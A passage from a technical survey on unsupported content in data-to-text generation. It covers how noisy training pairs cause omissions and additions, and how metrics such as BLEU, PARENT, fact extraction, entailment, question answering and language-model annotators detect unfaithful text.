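| Only omissions cleaned | 0.14% | 2.26% | 0.22% | 2.61% | 0.53% |
| Fully cleaned | 0.20% | 0.56% | 0.21% | 0.97% | 0.12% |

Full cleaning cut the error rate by 94% without the reranker and by 97% with it. Training on clean data without the reranker also gave a lower error rate (0.97%) than training on the original, noisy data with it (4.27%). A manual check of 100 texts from each version, all generated with the reranker, found 22 missing values after training on the original data and none after full cleaning.

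This is strong evidence that noisy pairs cause errors, but nearly all of the errors were omissions. Cleaning only the additions barely changed the total number of errors, and the manual check found no added values in any version. The cleaned training data also had more distinct sources (8,362 instead of 4,862), which may have helped by itself. Dušek and colleagues think accuracy mattered more than variety, but they left separating the two effects to future work.

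Their second test set, with cleaned sources, is more informative about additions because it has about 6.3 attributes per source instead of 6.9, which leaves more attributes that a generator could wrongly add. TGen without the reranker added 39.4 values per run after training on the original data. Cleaning only the additions from the training data cut this to 2.2, while cleaning only the omissions raised it to 49.4. With the reranker, cleaning only the additions cut the count from 45.6 to 6.0. Omissions also fell slightly, so the drop in additions didn't come just from the generator stating fewer facts. Dušek and colleagues conclude that cleaning the omissions reduced both kinds of error, but from these counts, each kind of noise seems to mainly produce its own kind of error. Full cleaning left 19.0 additions without the reranker, more than cleaning the additions alone, and it isn't clear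 why.

Omissions follow the same logic as the missing nationality, since a network trained on texts that skip attributes will skip some too. TGen without the reranker left out almost 16% of the values, while Toyama and colleagues' manual count implies that the training texts leave out about 5%. Dušek and colleagues suggest that the length of the test sources may play a part. Many of them contain all eight attributes, more than a typical training source has.

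Clean data did little for SC-LSTM, an older design that uses learned gates to control which attributes it has yet to express. Its error rate fell only from 31.5% to 29.4%, and its additions increased. Dušek and colleagues suspect that it performs poorly on E2E because it needs placeholders for more values than the dataset provides them for.

### Why biographies and match reports behave differently

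Studies of WikiBio and RotoWire report mostly additions, whereas E2E generators mostly omit facts. The nationality example suggests why. E2E's training sources have about 5.5 of the eight possible attributes, which leaves about 105,000 attributes blank across the 42,061 texts. Toyama and colleagues counted 10,028 added values, so workers filled only about one blank in ten. Leaving an attribute blank is therefore nearly always the most likely choice. E2E also has about eight reference texts per source, so when one worker adds a fact, several other texts for the same source usually lack it.

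WikiBio pairs each infobox with one reference, the opening sentence of a biography. Most of these sentences give a birth date and nationality even when the infobox lacks them, and because these additions are systematic, the network learns to make them. Omitting facts is less of a fault in WikiBio, because the sentence should cover only part of the infobox.

In RotoWire, the additions often share a form but differ in content. A sentence about a team's next game, for example, follows a set pattern, but the opponent changes and isn't listed in the box score. A network can learn to put such a sentence near the end of a report without having any basis for naming the opponent, much as with Burnette's YEAR. The reports are also long, which leaves room for many such sentences.

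### Adding noise on purpose

In *Construction of Paired Knowledge Graph-Text Datasets Informed by Cyclic Evaluation*, Mousavi, Zhan and colleagues (2023) added noise to clean data by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing between 10% and 50% of the triples in WebNLG. They then trained T5 to write text from triples and, separately, to extract triples from text. At 50% noise, the BLEU score of the generated text fell from 44.6 to 41.6, and the share of extracted triples that were correct fell from 90.0% to 83.7%.

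Since the researchers controlled the noise, it must have caused the decline. But BLEU only roughly measures unsupported content, because it also falls when a text is merely worded differently. Altering half the triples lowered BLEU by only three points, and altering a tenth lowered it by almost nothing. These small drops fit the causal account, because random noise rarely repeats the same addition often enough to make it the most likely choice. WikiBio's missing nationalities are systematic, so they should do more damage than the same amount of random noise, though Mousavi and colleagues did not test systematic noise.

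They also compared whole corpora by cyclic evaluation, in which one network turns triples into text and another turns the text back into triples. If the texts and triples in a corpus don't correspond, the networks should lose or add facts. The result is scored by F1, which combines the share of recovered triples that are correct with the share of original triples recovered. WebNLG, whose texts people wrote from the triples, scored 91.4. TeKGen and T-REx, which pair Wikipedia sentences with Wikidata automatically, scored 73.9 and 67.5. The researchers' own automatically built corpus, LAGRANGE, scored 84.3.

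These differences are harder to interpret than the results of the noise experiment, because the corpora also differ in subject, size and sentence length, and each score comes from the corpus's own test items. For example, when Mousavi and colleagues built LAGRANGE, they removed sentences that were too long for their number of triples, since no network can recover words that no triple supports. In the opposite cycle, from text to triples and back to text, this filtering raised BLEU from 34.6 to 46.3. But networks trained on the data from before and after filtering scored 46.0 and 46.3 when tested on the same LAGRANGE sentences, so most of the apparent gain came from easier test sentences.

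A study of later models has a similar weakness. Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models from the T5, OPT and Llama 2 families and sorted the test items into five groups by how far each reference text diverged from its source. The models' consistency scores fell as divergence rose, though less on E2E than on the two other datasets they examined. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones from the same family. But the groups differ in their test references, and all the models had the same training data for a given dataset, so the result doesn't show that divergence in the training data caused the fall. The scoring may also be partly responsible, because it largely compared the output with the reference text, and a faithful output can look inconsistent with a reference that contains different facts.

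### Uncertain predictions

When references disagree about what comes next, a well-trained network should spread its probability over several words. Entropy measures this spread:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

The sum runs over every word $v$ in the vocabulary. In the nationality example, with the other nationalities treated as one option, the entropy is about 1.09. If the table listed a nationality and the network gave it a probability of 0.98, with 0.01 on each alternative, the entropy would be about 0.11.

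Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, tested whether high entropy is associated with unsupported content. They trained a standard encoder-decoder on ToTTo, ranked its output sentences by average entropy, and had people judge the top, middle and bottom 5%.

| Average entropy | Faithful | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04–0.27 | 99.0% | 100.0% |
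| 0.83–0.89 | 78.9% | 87.3% |
| 1.83–3.74 | 41.3% | 46.0% |

The link between uncertainty and lower faithfulness is strong, but its cause is unclear. Fluency fell almost as steeply as faithfulness, so the most uncertain sentences may come from tables that the network handled badly overall. ToTTo's references are also fairly clean, so much of this uncertainty must come from something other than unaligned spans.

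Xiao and Wang tried to separate the sources of uncertainty by training five networks and comparing their predictions. If all five spread their probability over the same words, the uncertainty comes from the data (aleatoric uncertainty). If each gives a high probability to a different word, it comes from what the networks have learned (epistemic uncertainty). The uncertainty about the missing nationality is aleatoric, since all five networks should give "american" a probability of about 0.4. Yet epistemic uncertainty predicted unsupported words better, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.36, compared with 0.13 to 0.30 for aleatoric uncertainty. These correlations come from image captioning, where people write the captions while looking at the pictures, so they don't count against noisy data as the main cause of unsupported facts in text generated from structured data.

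Xiao and Wang changed beam search to penalise epistemic uncertainty and tested it on ToTTo. A moderate penalty raised the share of faithful texts from 79% to 84%, but fluency fell from 92% to 83%, and a stronger penalty brought faithfulness back down to 80%. With 100 texts per setting, these differences in faithfulness could be due to chance. Xiao and Wang also acknowledge that a very confident model can still hallucinate. For example, if 95% of the references for a certain kind of table added "american", the network would add it with hardly any uncertainty.

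### Additions that noisy pairs do not explain

Networks trained on ToTTo's cleaned references still make errors, and some of those that Parikh and colleagues print are plain misreadings of the table. Given a table about a 1939 rugby match that Western Province lost 17–6 to Transvaal, the network wrote that Western Province had won and that this was the first Currie Cup. From a table of storage devices with capacities of 512 megabytes and 1 gigabyte, it produced a sentence about "512 microdrive models". The share of faithful texts fell from 78.7% for tables whose set of headings also occurred in training to 74.2% for the rest.

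Other ToTTo errors do look like the effect of noisy pairs. One reference text says that the 1956 motorcycle season had six Grand Prix races, which a reader can work out by counting rows in the full table. The network received only the highlighted cells and their headings, which don't support that count, and it wrote "eight". In a sample of 100 references, 21 required some form of reasoning and 12 required background knowledge, so even a clean corpus can teach a network to state things that it can't derive.

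Pretraining is another source of unsupported facts, because a network can reproduce facts about a person that appeared in its pretraining text but not in the table. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a survey, lists pretraining among the causes, along with poor internal representations of the input and a tendency to choose common words for fluency.

A generator can also learn a false association from tables and texts that match perfectly. *Sticking to the Facts* describes a hypothetical training set with only one person named Walter, who is a pilot. The table and the reference text both give his occupation, so there is no error to clean. But a network can predict "pilot" from the name alone, without using the occupation entry, and the loss does not discourage this. Given a new table for a Walter with no listed occupation, the network may well call him a pilot.

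## Measuring unsupported content

Researchers usually score a generator by comparing its output with the reference texts in a test set. If a reference contains unsupported content, as 62% of those in WikiBio do, the generator scores higher for repeating that content and lower for leaving it out.

### Comparing only with the reference

The most common score, BLEU, calculates the share of a generated text's n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that also occur in the reference. It does this for each length from one to four words, averages the four shares, and lowers the result if the text is shorter than the reference. ROUGE, another common score, also measures overlap but puts more weight on how much of the reference the text reproduces.

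Dhingra and colleagues illustrate the problem with the infobox of the musician Michael Dahlquist. It lists his birthplace (Seattle, Washington), place of death (Skokie, Illinois) and occupation (drummer), but no band. The reference text calls him "a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". The table shows the scores of three made-up texts, which all give his name and dates and then call him a drummer. Dhingra and colleagues propose the PARENT score instead.

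| Rest of the text | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Nothing more | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU is highest for the text with the invented band because that text shares "in the" and "band" with the unsupported part of the reference. The text that stops at "drummer" contains nothing false, and nearly all its n-grams match, but the length penalty cuts its score by about a quarter. The last text adds a correct fact from the infobox, but BLEU counts "from" and "Washington" as mismatches because the reference lacks them. A text that copied the whole reference, including Silkworm, would get a perfect BLEU score of 1.0, although the infobox gives no evidence for that band.

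A method that removes unsupported content can therefore look like a failure, as Wang's purified basketball reports did when judged by BLEU.

### How PARENT works

PARENT stands for "Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table", where "entailed" means that a reader can infer the n-gram from the table. It compares the generated text $G$ with both the reference $R$ and the table $T$. Its precision counts an n-gram as correct if either $R$ or $T$ supports it. Its recall ignores the parts of $R$ that $T$ doesn't support.

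The calculation starts with an estimate of how likely it is that the table supports an n-gram $g$. The simpler of two versions takes the share of the n-gram's words that occur anywhere in the table, whether in a value or in an attribute name:

$$w(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}(g_j \in \bar{T})$$

Here $\bar{T}$ is the set of all words in the table, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the word $g_j$ is in the table and 0 otherwise. For "from Washington", $w$ is 1/2. The other version uses training pairs to estimate how often each word accompanies each table word. It can learn that "drums" supports "percussionist", but since it learns from divergent pairs, it could also learn that "historian" partly supports "american".

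The precision for n-grams of length $n$ is

$$E_p^n = \frac{\sum_{g}\left[\Pr(g\in R)+\Pr(g\notin R)\,w(g)\right]\#_G(g)}{\sum_{g}\#_G(g)}$$

where $\#_G(g)$ is the number of times $g$ occurs in the generated text. $\Pr(g\in R)$ is the share of those occurrences that the reference can match. It is normally 0 or 1, but if the text uses a word twice and the reference only once, it is 1/2. An n-gram that occurs in the reference therefore gets full credit, and any other n-gram gets $w(g)$.

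For single words, the calculation is easy to do by hand. Take the sentence "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer from Washington":

| Word | In the reference? | In the table? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Dahlquist | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| was | Yes | No | 1 |
| a | Yes | No | 1 |
| drummer | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| from | No | No | 0 |
| Washington | No | Yes | 1 |

The precision is 6/7, or 0.86. It would be 5/7, or 0.71, against the reference alone. If the sentence had "California" instead of "Washington", PARENT's precision would drop to 0.71, while precision against the reference alone would stay at 0.71. Only the comparison with the table distinguishes the true state from the false one. PARENT repeats the calculation for sequences of two, three and four words and takes the geometric mean of the four results to get $E_p$.

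Recall has two parts. The first measures how much of the reference the text reproduces, weighting each n-gram by the table's support for it:

$$E_r^n(R)=\frac{\sum_{g}\#_{G,R}(g)\,w(g)}{\sum_{g}\#_R(g)\,w(g)}$$

$\#_R(g)$ is the count of $g$ in the reference, and $\#_{G,R}(g)$ is the smaller of its counts in the two texts. "Silkworm" and "band" have a weight of 0, so omitting them carries no penalty at this step. The single words "was" and "a" also have a weight of 0, but "a drummer" has a weight of 1/2, so ordinary phrasing still counts in the longer n-grams. $E_r(R)$ is again the geometric mean over the four n-gram lengths.

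The second part measures how much of the table the text covers:

$$E_r(T)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(r_k,G)}{|r_k|}$$

The table has $K$ entries, and $|r_k|$ is the number of words in the value of entry $k$. LCS, the longest common subsequence, is the largest number of those words that occur in the text in the same order, with or without gaps. Without punctuation, Dahlquist's birth entry has five words: December, 22, 1965, Seattle and Washington. A text with only the date scores 3/5 for this entry, and adding "from Seattle, Washington" raises the score to 1.

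PARENT then combines the two recalls, and finally recall with precision:

$$E_r = E_r(R)^{1-\lambda}\,E_r(T)^{\lambda}, \qquad \text{PARENT}=\frac{2E_pE_r}{E_p+E_r}$$

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much table coverage matters. By default, $1-\lambda$ is the reference's own recall of the table, so a reference that covers little of its table gets little weight. In WikiBio, $\lambda$ averages 0.6. The metric multiplies the two recalls, so a text needs both to be reasonably high, and one that just lists the table's values scores poorly. A model's overall score is the average over the test set.

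### Agreement with human judgments

Dhingra and colleagues tested PARENT on the output of 16 models for 1,100 WikiBio tables. The models were a template system, two basic encoder-decoders and 13 settings of a network with a copying mechanism. About 500 crowd workers made 8,800 pairwise comparisons of texts, considering naturalness, faithfulness and informativeness together. The researchers converted these choices into one human score per model and correlated it with the automatic scores, first across four kinds of system and then across the 13 settings of the copying network.

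| Score | Four kinds of system | 13 settings of one network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.52 | −0.59 | −0.03 |
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| BLEU with the table as an extra reference | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Extracted facts, compared with the reference | 0.74 | −0.60 | 0.07 |
| Extracted facts, compared with the table | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| PARENT, word overlap | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

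Because the correlations are negative, a researcher who used ROUGE to choose among the 13 settings would tend to pick a worse one. Comparing the text with the table clearly helps, whichever method is used. In the comparison of settings, PARENT did no better than extracting facts and checking them against the table. Its advantage comes from the other column, which has only four data points.

Tuning $\lambda$ to the human judgments raised PARENT's average correlation with them to 0.91, but this is better read as an upper limit because the same judgments were used for testing. Removing the table weights $w(g)$ lowered the average from 0.84 to 0.17, and removing table recall lowered it to 0.33. PARENT also stayed reliable as the share of divergent references in the test set changed, while BLEU's correlation varied a lot.

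These correlations concern overall quality, so they don't isolate faithfulness. A score could correlate well partly because it measures coverage, which the workers also considered.

PARENT is much weaker on individual texts. Given two texts for the same table, it matched the worker's choice about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% for guessing. Only one worker judged each pair, so some of the disagreement must come from the workers, but the study does not report how often two workers would agree. PARENT can help rank models over a large test set, but it is poor at detecting whether a given biography contains an unsupported fact.

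### What PARENT misses

PARENT gives full credit to an unsupported word if the reference contains it. For example, "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer in Silkworm" has a word precision of 7/7, higher than the sentence about Washington. Dhingra and colleagues accept this because a system is very unlikely to generate "Silkworm" when the table does not list it.

That is reasonable for rare additions but not for the common ones that generators learn from noisy data. In the earlier example of the missing nationality, PARENT would give full credit for precision to the 400 cases where the reference also contained "american". A model pretrained on Wikipedia might even contain information about Silkworm.

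Word overlap also misses paraphrases. If a text calls Dahlquist a "percussionist", the word gets no credit, because neither the table nor the reference contains it. Dhingra and colleagues suggest comparing word meanings with embeddings where paraphrase matters, but did not test this.

A third weakness is that the table check ignores which entry a word comes from. "Michael Dahlquist died in Seattle" contradicts the infobox, but its precision is exactly the same as that of "Michael Dahlquist died in Skokie", since both place names are in the table. Detecting this kind of error requires a method that checks facts rather than words. The main options differ in what they compare and what they produce:

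| Method | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human error marking | The text with any data the annotators can find | A list of errors, each with a type |
| Fact extraction | Facts found in the text with records in the source | The share of extracted facts that are correct |
| Textual entailment | The text with the source facts written as sentences | A verdict: correct, omission, unsupported content, or both |
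| Question answering | Answers found in the text with answers found in the source | A score for how well the answers match |

### People marking errors

Careful human marking is the standard for judging the other methods. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, describe a procedure for basketball reports. Three annotators mark, categorize and correct each error, and the final list follows the majority. The categories are numbers, names (including days of the week), other words, context, statements that nobody can reasonably check, and a rarely used "other". A context error is a statement that is literally true but misleading. For example, if the statement that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points" follows a description of the Grizzlies' leading scorer, readers will assume that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, but he played for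 the other team.

Even a simple error can have several corrections. If a report gives Lou Williams the 30 points and 6 rebounds that belong to Solomon Hill, an annotator could correct the name or both numbers. The rule is to choose the correction with the fewest changes, so this counts as one wrong name.

The work requires skilled annotators. Eighteen crowd workers tried the qualifying test, which required them to find at least 70% of the known errors in a text, and three went on to do the main task. Annotating each 300-word report cost about $30 and took half an hour of a researcher's time. Across 21 reports from three neural generators, the annotators found 418 errors, about 20 per report. These included 184 wrong numbers, 105 wrong names and 80 wrong words.

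After the researchers corrected marks that broke the guidelines, agreement on the type of error was high, with a kappa of 0.79. All three annotators agreed on 124 of the 184 number errors but on only 29 of the 80 word errors. When one annotator disagreed, they had usually overlooked the error.

However, the procedure measures factual accuracy rather than faithfulness to the input. If a generator has no schedule data but names a team's next opponent correctly, these rules count no error. Thomson and Reiter argue that this is closer to what readers want, and easier for annotators who know basketball. This choice makes little difference for these generators, because their statements about the next game were usually wrong. It would matter more for a model with a lot of background knowledge, because the procedure would not count true but unsupported additions.

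### Extracting facts and checking them

Wiseman and colleagues automated the check for basketball by turning the generated text back into records. Their extractor pairs each name with each number in the same sentence and predicts their relation, if any. In a sentence about Miami's 103–95 defeat, it might classify the relation between "Miami Heat" and "95" as points. A program can then look up the resulting record in the box score.

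Training the extractor requires no human labels. If a name and number in a reference text match a record, the type of that record serves as the label. Sometimes a pair matches several records, such as when a player has five rebounds and five assists, so the training loss accepts any of the matching types:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{e,m}\log\sum_{t'\in t(e,m)} p(t' \mid e,m)$$

Here $e$ is the name, $m$ the number and $t(e,m)$ the set of types that fit, or "none" if no record matches. On held-out data, the extractor was over 90% accurate and found about 60% of the relations that the records allow.

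The extracted records give three scores. Relation generation measures how many records there are and what share of them the box score confirms. Content selection compares the records with those extracted from the reference, and content ordering compares the order of the two lists. Only relation generation checks the text against the source. Content selection has the same weakness as BLEU on divergent data, which may be why its WikiBio counterpart correlated at −0.60 with human judgments across the 13 settings.

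Thomson and Reiter tested an extended version of the relation generation metric against their human annotations. The metric found 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors, and it cannot detect other kinds. It missed an incorrect half-time score, for example, because the box score lists points only by quarter and for the whole game. When it did flag an error, it was correct 57% of the time for numbers and 76% for names. Papers have reported relation generation precision above 90% for their systems, but this covers only statements that the extractor can recognise.

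The method is also hard to transfer. To use it on WikiBio, where infoboxes have no fixed set of attributes, Dhingra and colleagues had to train a new extractor. Its F-score for recovering the infobox from the reference text was only 35%, partly because the text left out some of the infobox facts. The metric based on this extractor still ranked models about as well as PARENT did.

Other researchers have since built better detectors for basketball reports. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, report on a shared task in which four teams tried to find the errors that people had marked in 30 new texts. In the table, recall is the share of the marked errors that a method found, and precision is the share of its error reports that were correct.

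| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Laval, automatic highlighting plus one human annotator | 84% | 88% |
| Charles–UPF, automatic | 69% | 76% |
| Japanese Literature institute, automatic | 52% | 49% |
| Laval, automatic highlighting only | 50% | 33% |
| Eurecom, automatic | 8% | 31% |

The Charles–UPF system uses rules to write sentences about everything it can derive from the game data. It selects the ones most similar to the sentence under test and gives them, along with that sentence, to a language model trained to label errors. The system found about three quarters of the wrong names and numbers but none of the context errors or uncheckable statements. Laval's automatic system was the only one to find any uncheckable statements, and about four in five of its reports in that category were false alarms.

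All the automatic systems missed the same 84 of the 622 errors. Only 27 of these were simple mistakes such as a wrong name. Another 26 involved comparisons between teams, including a claim that the Nets were "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". Another 14 appeared in phrases like "the only other Net to reach double figures", which require checking every player on the team and the preceding text.

### Entailment and question answering

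For shorter texts, a general-purpose language-inference model can replace the extractor. Given a premise and a hypothesis, the model predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) turns each source fact into a sentence with a simple template, then tests whether the text follows from the facts and whether each fact follows from the text. This puts into practice the two-way definition that van Deemter builds on.

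In their example, the source lists a place called Blue Spice as a pub by the riverside. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

| Premise | Hypothesis | Probability that it follows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Blue Spice is a pub | 0.04 | Omission |
| The text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside | 0.97 | Expressed |
| Both facts | The text | 0.11 | Unsupported content |

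The check for omissions tests one fact at a time, so it identifies any that are missing. The check for unsupported content tests the whole text as one hypothesis, so it doesn't show that the part about kids caused the failure. If a text should cover just some of the facts, as in WikiBio, only the check for unsupported content makes sense.

On E2E, the method's judgement of whether a text was correct matched that of a handwritten script, of the kind used to compute slot error rates, for 93% of system outputs. On WebNLG, it matched human ratings for over 75%. When Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements on each dataset, they sided with their own method in 45 cases for E2E and 42 for WebNLG. In one of these E2E cases, the method caught the unsupported phrase "with full service", which the script had no pattern to detect. The method's mistakes included rejecting "cheap" for a price range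 below £20. Measured against expert labels, its accuracy was 98% on the output of one generator but 70% on human-written E2E texts, which are more varied.

*Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) compares a text with its source through questions. One network generates questions and answers from the text, and another tries to answer the same questions from the table. The process also runs in reverse, with questions from the table and answers from the text, and the score averages how closely the answers match. In one example, the source lists a discovery by James Craig Watson and the cause of his death, but a garbled output says someone died in California. The source doesn't give a place of death, so the question of where he died scores 0.

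The researchers had no large set of questions about tables to train on, so they generated questions from the reference texts and paired them with the tables. When a reference text contains facts missing from its table, some of these questions can't be answered from the table, which could teach the network to guess.

| Correlation with human ratings of meaning | WebNLG | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.51 | 0.08 |
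| PARENT | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Data-QuestEval | 0.74 | 0.18 |

Data-QuestEval did best on both datasets. Its WikiBio correlation of 0.18 was the only significant one, but it is still very weak. PARENT's correlation was 0.10, whereas Dhingra and colleagues found 0.84 on the same dataset. This is probably because they compared average scores for whole models, some much worse than others, while the 0.10 comes from comparing individual texts from three fairly good models.

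### Language models as annotators

A large language model can take the source, the text and a set of guidelines, and list the errors with a category and explanation for each. This needs no reference text, extractor or templates. A typical prompt, from *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), includes a category for facts that "cannot be checked in the data". One of its examples is the word "Indian" where the data list no nationality.

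Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, compared six models with crowd workers as annotators of 1,200 generated weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Of the 230 workers who took a qualifying test, 50 passed. Annotators marked contradictions, uncheckable and misleading statements, and some faults of style. The researchers measured agreement with an F1 score based on how many characters two annotators' marks share. A stricter version counts an overlap only if both annotators chose the same category.

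| Model, compared with crowd workers | F1, same category | F1, any category |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.18 | 0.38 |

These figures are low, but people don't agree well on this task either. The best models matched or exceeded the average agreement between two crowd workers. The researchers reached an F1 of only 0.44 with each other on 12 texts, using the stricter version. Some models also reported errors too readily. GPT-4o marked at least one error in 95% of the texts, whereas the workers did so in 71%.

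Kasner and colleagues then checked 108 of the models' marks and 108 of the workers' marks by hand. They judged 52 of the models' marks fully correct and 26 wrong, compared with 49 and 31 for the workers. Most of the rest had the wrong category or were only partly correct. The models' sample contained equal numbers from each category, so the rare categories had a large influence. GPT-4o, Llama and Claude produced 24 of the models' 26 wrong marks, but differences between models are uncertain because only 18 marks were checked for each. Some of the wrong marks resulted from misreading the data, such as claiming that wind speeds were missing when they were there.

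Crowd workers are therefore a weak standard to measure models against, and a model that disagrees with them may be right. Marking 1,000 texts also cost only $3.60 with o3-mini, compared with about $500 with crowd workers. In prompt tests with Llama and DeepSeek-R1, detailed guidelines improved both models' results, while adding five worked examples helped Llama but made DeepSeek-R1 worse. Marking spans cannot capture omissions, since a missing fact has no words to mark.

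Results were worse in *Real-World Summarization* (2025). On longer texts, two people agreed with each other with an F1 of 0.34 when categories were ignored. GPT-4o reached 0.19 with one of them, and Gemma 3 reached 0.16. The models reported more errors when they were asked to be more lenient and shown an example of a correct text.

Training a model specifically for the task is another option. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, fine-tuned models to label each source fact as correct, incorrect or omitted, and to list the extra facts in the text. They made training examples from clean pairs. Deleting a fact from the source, for example, turns the words that express it into extra content. From the labels, they calculate

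$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{incorrect}+\text{extra}}$$

In one of their examples, a text about Marie Curie expresses three facts correctly, gives the wrong city of birth, and adds two facts, her husband and her move to Paris. Its precision is therefore 3/6.

The best fine-tuned model, with 8 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.89 with human precision ratings on WebNLG texts. GPT-5.1 with a prompt reached 0.81, the entailment method 0.73 and Data-QuestEval 0.61. But a 14-billion-parameter model with the same training reached only 0.60, so the result for the best of the 11 fine-tuned models probably overstates how well the approach works. When people checked individual errors in KELM, a noisy, automatically generated corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model and GPT-5.1 had nearly equal F1 scores of 69% and 68%. GPT-5.1 found more of the errors but raised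 more false alarms.

Extra facts were the hardest errors to detect. On artificial errors in WebNLG, GPT-5.1 scored an F1 of 82% for omitted facts, 78% for incorrect ones and 18% for extra ones. The test exaggerates the gap because the detector must word each fact exactly as the answer key does. It can copy an omitted fact from the source, but it has to choose the wording of an extra fact itself. The fine-tuned models scored up to 82% on extra facts, partly because they were trained on examples in the same format.

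On real E2E outputs, no method was good at identifying texts with added content. The entailment method had the highest F1, 32%, and the best fine-tuned model reached 24%. The scores were low partly because the human labels were inconsistent. Agreement on whether a text added something was only 0.10 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance, so even a perfect detector would have scored badly.

Outputs from better generators are harder to judge. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) compared two language-model judges, DeepSeek and GLM, with manual labels on 110 WebNLG outputs from each of two generators, T5-Large (an older fine-tuned network) and Nemotron-3-Ultra (a recent large model working from a prompt).

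| Generator | Unfaithful texts, by manual label | Found by DeepSeek | DeepSeek's false alarms | Found by GLM | GLM's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 14 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 9 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Agreement with the manual labels, measured by kappa, was 0.56 for DeepSeek and 0.75 for GLM on T5-Large, but about zero for both on Nemotron. According to the study, the judges agree where real errors exist and otherwise raise false alarms of their own. However, the annotators found nine unfaithful Nemotron texts, and the judges missed nearly all of them. When T5 fails, it usually garbles the whole text, which is easy to notice. The Nemotron errors may be subtler, or they may be borderline cases that another annotator would have accepted. Either way, a low error count from a language-model judge is weak evidence that a strong generator is faithful, unless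 people have checked a sample of the same texts.

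## Finding which words match which facts

A human reader can see that "married to Frances H. Flaherty" expresses the spouse entry and that "from 1914" matches nothing in the infobox. A training corpus pairs a whole text with a whole table without marking these matches, and a corpus such as WikiBio has far too many pairs to annotate word by word. To train a generator only on the supported words, researchers need a program that infers which words match which facts.

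Looking for identical words can miss real matches and find false ones. The Flaherty infobox has an entry called "Spouse" but does not contain the word "married". In a table of basketball statistics, nearly every small number occurs somewhere, so a match may be accidental. The alternative is to look for patterns across the whole corpus. If "married" is common in texts whose tables have a spouse entry and rare in other texts, the word probably corresponds to the entry. But this evidence can mislead, because wedding years also occur mainly in texts about people with a spouse entry, although the entry does not give the year.

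### Probabilistic aligners

*Learning Semantic Correspondences with Less Supervision* (Liang, Jordan and Klein, 2009) presents an influential early aligner. Its model treats a text as the result of three random choices: which records to describe, which fields of each record to include, and which words to use for each field. In a weather forecast, for example, the choices might be the temperature record, its minimum field and the words "low around 43". An extra null record, with its own word probabilities, accounts for words that refer to nothing in the data.

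Numbers in the text can differ slightly from those in the data. The model learns how often writers copy a value, round it or change it a little. Forecasters often rounded wind speeds to a multiple of five, so a wind speed of 13 in the data can match "15" in the text.

The corpus doesn't mark any of these choices, so the model infers them by expectation maximization. It starts with uniform probabilities and calculates the likelihood of each way of dividing the text and linking it to records. It then re-estimates the probabilities, weighting each possibility by its likelihood, and repeats both steps. Liang and colleagues tested the result against links that people had made between records and lines of text (clauses or sentences).

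| Domain | Words per text | Records per text | Human-made links per text | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot football | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 80.5% |
| Weather forecasts | 28.7 | 36.0 | 5.8 | 75.0% |
| American football reports | 969.0 | 329.0 | 24.3 | 53.2% |

The American football reports resemble RotoWire most closely, and most of their text does not refer to any record. A simple rule that matches numbers and names reached 26.7% on these reports, while two systems trained on human-made links reached 68.6% and 80.3%.

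Some of the errors come from misleading correlations. The robot football data often contain a record that the ball has stopped, which the commentators never mention. The model linked this record to remarks such as "pink2 holds onto the ball", which match no record but tend to occur at the same moments. In the weather data, it learned to link a mostly overcast sky to words about rainfall. The model could have assigned such words to the null record, but linking them to a record that often accompanies them makes the text more probable.

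The model also needs separate word probabilities for each field of each record type. That is manageable for the 12 record types in the weather data but difficult for Wikipedia infoboxes, where a scientist and a swimmer have different properties and many properties are rare.

### Matching each word to its best fact

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata avoid separate probabilities by representing facts and words as vectors in the same space, so that similar properties can share what the network learns. They treat alignment as multi-instance learning. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) defines this as learning from sets of items, called bags, where only the bag has a label. Here, the label is that a sentence and a set of facts belong together, and the network has to learn which words and facts account for that match.

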